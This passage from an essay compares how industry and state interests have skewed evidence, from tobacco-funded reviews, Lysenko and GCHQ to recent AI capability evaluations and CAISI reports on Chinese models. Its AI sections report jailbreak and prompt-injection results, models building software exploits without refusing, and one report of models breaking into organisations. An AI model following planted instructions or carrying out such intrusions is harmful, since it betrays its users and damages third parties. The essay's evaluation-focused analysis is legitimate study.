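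The proposed rule was clever because it was plausible. Small increases in risk are harder to separate from errors and other causes, so a scientist could sincerely support a threshold without knowing who was promoting it. Rejecting the rule because of the company's motive would also be an example of the genetic fallacy. The objection to the rule is that epidemiologists can confirm small risks through large samples, repeated studies and a plausible biological cause, and the rule would have made all of that evidence irrelevant.

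### Sponsored trials of drugs and devices

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has examined whether sponsorship by manufacturers affects research on drugs and medical devices. The 2017 version of its review, led by Andreas Lundh, covered 75 papers comparing sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies reported favourable results about 1.27 times as often as other studies and drew favourable conclusions about 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their results.

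Publication bias explains some of the difference. But Lundh's group also compared the studies on the standard checklist for judging a trial's reliability, which covers, for example, whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most items, and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). The group concluded that there was an industry bias that the usual checks did not explain.

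A trial can meet the accepted standard of reliability and still favour its sponsor. A company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, or measure the one symptom that its drug relieves best. Random assignment and blinding don't prevent this. Another, innocent explanation is that companies choose their trials carefully and spend mainly on products that are likely to work. This could account for some of the favourable results, but not for conclusions that go beyond the results.

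This evidence moderately supports the standards claim. The checklist omits something important, and the omission helps manufacturers. But the people who wrote it were trying to catch bad trials, and the gap can be explained without supposing that the industry put it there deliberately. As we would expect from Elster's objection, an institution can benefit from a flawed standard that it had no part in making.

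### Soviet genetics under Lysenko

The Soviet state openly decided which theory of heredity counted as reliable. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko claimed that he could change the inherited qualities of crops by changing their growing conditions. He rejected genes and the theory of heredity based on Gregor Mendel's experiments. He promised quick increases in harvests, which the government badly wanted. Soviet police arrested his chief opponent, the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and Vavilov died in prison in 1943. In August 1948, at a meeting of the agricultural academy, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities then dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and withdrew textbooks. Lysenko controlled the field until the mid-1960s.

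The change in standards was as important as the suppression through arrests and closures. Lysenko dismissed the use of statistics in biology and offered questionnaires from collective farms as proof that his methods worked, although farm managers had good reason to report success. His supporters judged theories partly by their politics and condemned genetics as bourgeois. This made the genetic fallacy, judging an idea by its origin, into state policy, and they justified it with a theory descended from Marx's account of ideas.

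Stalin was not consistent about this. The historian Kirill Rossianov found that Stalin had edited Lysenko's 1948 speech and removed much of the language about "bourgeois" science. Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" beside the statement that all science depends on class and asked about mathematics, but he still backed Lysenko. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Soviet leaders could think only in the categories of their class. Lysenko's rise had more to do with promises, patronage and fear, mechanisms that Elster could accept.

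Foucault remembered the Lysenko affair as the source of many of his generation's questions about power and knowledge. The affair supports his claim that political institutions can change which methods and which people have authority. It also shows the limit of such a change, because Soviet officials could decide what counted as true in a Soviet journal but could not change how crops grew. Geneticists working under other institutions abroad continued to get results that anyone could check.

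Soviet physicists fared better. Ideologues planned a conference in 1949 to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics, but the authorities cancelled it. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, reports a story that the project's scientific director had warned there would be no bomb without those theories. Whether or not the story is true, a state that needs a working weapon has strong reasons to tolerate accurate physics. It can tolerate bad biology for longer, because a poor harvest has many possible causes and officials can blame any of them.

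### Secret mathematics at GCHQ

A secretive state body can also know more than the public and be right. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that in principle they didn't need to. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, which anyone can use to encode a message. Decoding the message requires the primes, and nobody knows how to recover them from a large enough product in a reasonable time with ordinary computers. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, worked out a related way to agree on a key.

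GCHQ kept all this secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a system very like Cocks's in 1977. They became famous for it. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

GCHQ broke Merton's rule against secrecy as completely as Lysenko's supporters broke Merton's rule of universalism, yet its mathematicians held a true belief for good reasons. A few qualified colleagues could check the proof, and no one's career depended on its being wrong. The agency also had good reason to look for mistakes, since an enemy would exploit them. The case therefore supports the suppression claim but counts against the standards claim, because serving a state did not corrupt the agency's judgment of what was reliable.

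Secrecy still held the agency back. GCHQ made little use of the discovery for years, while outsiders who could discuss it freely made it the basis of secure commerce on the internet. Criticism can catch errors, and it also helps people see how a truth can be used. The case may also make secret institutions look better than they are, because GCHQ could eventually reveal its success with pride, whereas an agency that discovers its secret beliefs were false has little reason to announce it.

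### Would the opposite result have been accepted and published?

These cases suggest a test that doesn't require knowing an institution's motives. If the same people had done equally careful work and found the opposite of a result that suits the institution, would it have accepted their finding as reliable, and would it have let others see it? Rejecting the finding would suggest distorted standards, and withholding it would suggest suppression.

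| Case | Would it have accepted the opposite result? | Would it have published it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with tobacco industry ties | Rarely: 2 of 31 concluded that passive smoking was harmful | Rarely, though others could and did |
| Manufacturers of drugs and devices | Often, but sometimes with a more flattering conclusion | Less often than a favourable result |
| Soviet biology after 1948 | No | No |
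| GCHQ's cryptographers | Yes: they would have believed a colleague who broke the method | No |

The test also shows how much a finding should change a reader's belief. Doctors now know that passive smoking is harmful, but 94% of the reviewers with industry ties said that it wasn't. Even if they would always have said "not harmful" when smoke was harmless, a reader who began with a 50% belief that passive smoking was harmless should have raised it to no more than 52% after reading one of their "not harmful" reviews. Reviewers without ties wrongly said "not harmful" only 13% of the time. If they would have said it 90% of the time about a harmless substance, one such review from them should have raised the same reader's belief to about 87%. These calculations treat each review as an independent draw from its group, which is a simplification, but a clear difference would remain even after substantial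 corrections.

By the same reasoning, a finding that goes against an institution's interest deserves extra attention. The two reviewers with tobacco ties who concluded that passive smoking was harmful told readers much more than the other 29 did.

Researchers can sometimes run the test as an experiment. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper with the same methods but different results. Reviewers rated the methods more harshly when the results contradicted their own theory. No company or government had pressured them, so a failure of this test doesn't prove that power is to blame. Researchers would also have to show that the failures follow an institution's interests and identify the mechanism that connects the two.

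A community can also be right to treat opposite results differently. Physicists should demand more evidence from someone who claims to have built a perpetual motion machine than from someone who failed to build one, because centuries of experience give them reason to expect failure. The fair test is whether an institution demands more evidence for an unwelcome result than earlier evidence justifies. Outsiders can judge this more easily if the institution has said beforehand which methods it will accept and which results would change its conclusion. Otherwise they have to search its record for times when it accepted a conclusion that made it lose money or power.

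## Whether company and state interests have skewed AI evaluations, and in which direction

Critics accuse AI developers of both hiding and exaggerating how dangerous their models are. They accuse governments of publishing foreign companies' faults more readily than those of domestic ones, and of testing only the harms that worry states and owners. A useful test of each claim is whether the institution would have accepted and published the opposite result. The evidence is strongest for the claim about foreign companies, because the US government has openly ordered its testing centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

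### Understating danger to release sooner

Outside testers have several times found more dangerous capability than developers reported, as we would expect if developers understated danger. SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 did better at virology than o1, although OpenAI's easier version of the test had shown no difference. METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same model on a set of AI-research tasks. But an honest tester in a hurry would make the same kind of error, because weak elicitation usually lowers a score and rarely raises it. People also tend to publish the more striking discrepancies.

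Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, is a clearer case. It released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026 and advertised the model's coding ability, but reported no results on cyberattacks or safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building software exploits. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

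Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Z.ai's account of the model's usefulness was therefore flattering, and it published nothing about the model's dangers. This is consistent with a commercial motive. Z.ai may have withheld bad results from tests for dangerous capabilities, or never run such tests.

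The main evidence against the claim that company interests have skewed evaluations is that developers sometimes publish results that hurt them. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished some tests late and left out basic elicitation techniques, and in 2026 it announced that its models had broken into three organisations. OpenAI gave up revenue when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases don't show how many other unwelcome findings the two companies keep to themselves.

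Current tests also leave a lot of room for judgment. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A team that wants to release a model can interpret an ambiguous result in favor of release without hiding anything.

### Overstating danger: the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

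In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and restricted access to the model. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat such announcements as advertising aimed at customers and investors, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell freely is also telling buyers how powerful it is.

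Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, told Mashable that Anthropic had left out three things experts needed to judge its claim: the rate of false positives (reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws), a comparison with existing security tools, and the amount of work human reviewers had done. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on 198 manual reviews. It also cited an analysis by the software company Red Hat, which found that many of the bugs were not security problems.

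If Anthropic had chosen the 198 reports at random, the share that reviewers confirmed would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. The sample's size matters less than how Anthropic chose the reports and what the reviewers counted as severe.

Another dispute concerns a test on the Firefox browser. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that Mythos Preview attacked only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the browser's other defences. An older Claude model had already found the crashes that Mythos Preview had to exploit. The test therefore measured whether the model could turn known bugs into working attacks, which is a real skill but not enough to break into a user's browser. The post took these details from Anthropic's own model report, so the company had disclosed the test's limits, even if its publicity gave a different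 impression.

Outside tests can settle part of the dispute. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI includes its own scores for Mythos Preview with the external safeguards switched off. The table lists them beside an earlier CAISI result for Opus 4.6 and a score that Anthropic published, taken from *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

| Test | Tester | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
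| CyberGym: exploiting real software flaws | Anthropic | 83.1% | Opus 4.6: 66.6% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | CAISI | 57.2% | GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Opus 4.8: 38.1% |
| CTF-Archive: 285 difficult hacking challenges | CAISI | 65.6% | GPT-5.5: 70.5%; Opus 4.6: 46% |

On ExploitBench, which tests much the same skill as the disputed Firefox test, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points. UK AISI also found Mythos Preview well ahead of Opus 4.6 on a simulated network attack. These results count against the computer scientist Newport's suggestion, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks.

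On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview (the five-point gap is within the margin of error). CAISI published GPT-5.5's score on 1 May, less than a month after Anthropic's announcement, and OpenAI had already released the model to the public with safeguards. Mythos Preview was therefore as capable as Anthropic suggested in at least one important respect, but it was not uniquely capable for long.

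Neither institute checked the claim about thousands of flaws. Anthropic had disclosed more than 5,000 flaws by November, which supports the number but does not show how severe the flaws are. Khlaaf's question about false positives is still valid.

There is less evidence for the related claim that developers exaggerate danger to get rules that suit them. The Hindustan Times noted that OpenAI published a policy blueprint in June calling for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and an established company might prefer a testing system it already knows how to work with. But a reputation for danger can also hurt a developer, as it did that month when export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models. Opponents of regulation can exaggerate too. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July, the investor and presidential adviser David Sacks cited its success as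 a reason not to make companies seek approval for new models, according to ANI's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). K3 had topped a coding leaderboard, but a week later government testers found it far behind the best American models at cyberattacks.

Critics who accuse developers of both hiding and exaggerating dangerous capabilities need to specify in advance which result a company would prefer. Otherwise they can explain a low score as concealment and a high one as advertising, and no result could count against them. Readers can better judge the direction of any skew from the details a report omits. Omitting that elicitation was weak makes a model look safer, while omitting false positives makes it look more powerful.

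### American reports on Chinese models

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek lagged behind the American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions an attacker had planted. Under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals), the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

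Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's results to promote American products. He called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI was also acting under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. NIST mentions no similar order for American models.

Hartford, a developer who makes models with few restrictions, called CAISI's report a political attack in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025). He wrongly says that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models. One of the four American models was gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had released. His other objections are better. CAISI tested how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives but did not run a similar test for American narratives, and it used private benchmarks that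 outsiders can't repeat.

CAISI's later reports partly answer these objections, because they include results that favour the Chinese models.

| Models and date of report | Unfavourable finding | Favourable finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese | Only about 7% in English; scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test |
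| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind the best American models | Cheaper than a similar American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Did not refuse to build exploits | Resisted all the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried |

The price finding is the most telling because CAISI (2026) reversed its conclusion from seven months earlier about DeepSeek's cost, so it evidently could publish a result that helped a Chinese competitor. CAISI similarly described Kimi K2 Thinking as an advance on previous open-weight models.

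DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI said it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Much of the gap appeared on tests whose questions were not public. The public questions may have been in V4 Pro's training data, or CAISI may have built tests that suited American models. The first explanation looks more likely, because V4 Pro also did badly on a private reasoning test from the independent ARC Prize Foundation, scoring 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model, which fits UK AISI's estimate that the best Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, although the two institutes work closely together.

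The reports therefore look broadly accurate, but there is stronger evidence of bias in the choice of which models get a report. In 2024, the American institute published its tests of two American models, in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) and a technical report on OpenAI's o1. Since the change of administration, the scores CAISI has published for American models appear mostly as comparisons in its reports on Chinese models.

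CAISI did not immediately stop publishing after the White House reportedly told it to in June. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, followed by *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

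Shen (2026) observed in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the American models, so readers couldn't tell which products had earned the American scores. Anyone worried about cyberattacks should find those scores more alarming than K3's, but the announcement presented them as a standard that K3 had failed to meet.

Part of the difference has an innocent explanation, which is that CAISI needs nobody's permission to test a model with open weights. But open weights don't explain all of it. The institutes published their K3 results on 23 July, while Moonshot AI was still preparing to release the weights. They could publish equally quick results on an American model that customers can already use, and CAISI could give gpt-oss its own report.

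Some politicians also value the reports because they expose a rival's flaws. Senator Budd, in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish, praised its work for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. By comparison, UK AISI has published alarming results for named American models as well as Chinese ones. But Britain has fewer developers of its own to protect, so its record doesn't show what it would do if a British company stood to lose.

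### Which harms get tested

The critics' fourth claim is about what is tested, not the results. When UK AISI was still the AI Safety Institute, an early version of its website listed cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomy and safeguards as the subjects of its evaluations. When ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, they said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Lutnick renamed the American institute that June and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The earlier British list suggests that the renamings confirmed existing priorities more than they created new ones.

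CAISI's more recent work follows the same pattern. Its partnership with the data company Scale AI produced a first benchmark in autumn 2026, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that the administration's focus on national security was overshadowing risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

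Several scholars blame the way AI research is funded. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that large technology companies fund universities for some of the same reasons tobacco companies did, including to influence which questions researchers ask. At four leading universities, they found that most of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had financial ties to such companies. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, added that academics depend on these companies for computing power and data as well as money. She compared the companies' influence to the US military's influence on science during the Cold War.

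In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Whittaker made a similar criticism about weapons. They argued that concern about what terrorists might do with AI had distracted attention from what armed forces already do with it, such as choosing targets and analysing surveillance data. A government that tests whether a model could help its enemies make weapons, but publishes nothing about how its own forces use similar models, leaves out a danger for which it would itself be responsible.

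Defenders of the current priorities have several good replies. A pandemic or an attack on a power grid could kill thousands of people, and nobody could undo it. Only a few bodies have the secret knowledge and early access needed to test for these dangers, whereas university researchers can study bias using public models. Other agencies already enforce discrimination and consumer protection laws. Harm to workers depends heavily on what employers do with a model, so a test before release can't measure it well. Economists need data on how people use the model after release, but Wan and colleagues found that companies were especially secretive about usage and economic impact.

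These replies justify giving weapons and hacking a high priority, but they don't show that the present balance is right. That depends partly on how much weight people give to a small chance of disaster compared with smaller harms happening now. The opposite-result test is hard to apply here because there may be no result to judge. If staff at the British institute suspected that a model made recruitment software reject minority applicants, their official remit would give them little reason to investigate.

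The claim also fits states better than developers' owners. A government has an obvious interest in knowing whether a model could attack its networks. Owners might prefer not to test a model for biological-weapons capabilities, since a bad result could delay a release. They benefit from the current priorities only if these tests draw attention away from harms that would be more expensive for them to fix, which is much harder to show.

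### Shared staff and funding

People often move between AI companies, evaluators and governments. By February 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited senior staff from Google DeepMind. Dean Ball advised the White House on AI before he joined OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Kevin Klyman, who helped lead the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google that October.

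The same groups have financial ties. METR accepts free computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. Scale AI helps CAISI build tests but also sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety rely entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they have chosen. "Entirely" is an overstatement, given the work of CAISI and UK AISI, but these two institutes also need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

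These connections could skew results because an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of more work or a better job, and people who trained at the same few companies may share assumptions that none of them notices. METR has admitted that its wish to stay on good terms with developers affected its judgment while drafting its report on the Hugging Face attack. But the connections also have an innocent cause, since few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do learned at the companies that build these models.

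An industry connection doesn't reliably predict a favourable result, either. Google's score fell six points from the previous year in the index that Klyman worked on. The index's researchers had finalised the scores before he changed jobs, and they disclosed the move and had a colleague review his contributions. A connection to industry can also count against someone. Some officials at CAISI thought the White House had forced out a new director partly because he came from Anthropic.

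Better evidence would come from a study like the one on passive smoking, which compared the conclusions of authors with and without industry ties. Researchers would need evaluators of both kinds to test the same models with similar access. At present, the evaluators with the best access are usually those a developer has invited. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and provide independent funding, which might make such a comparison possible.
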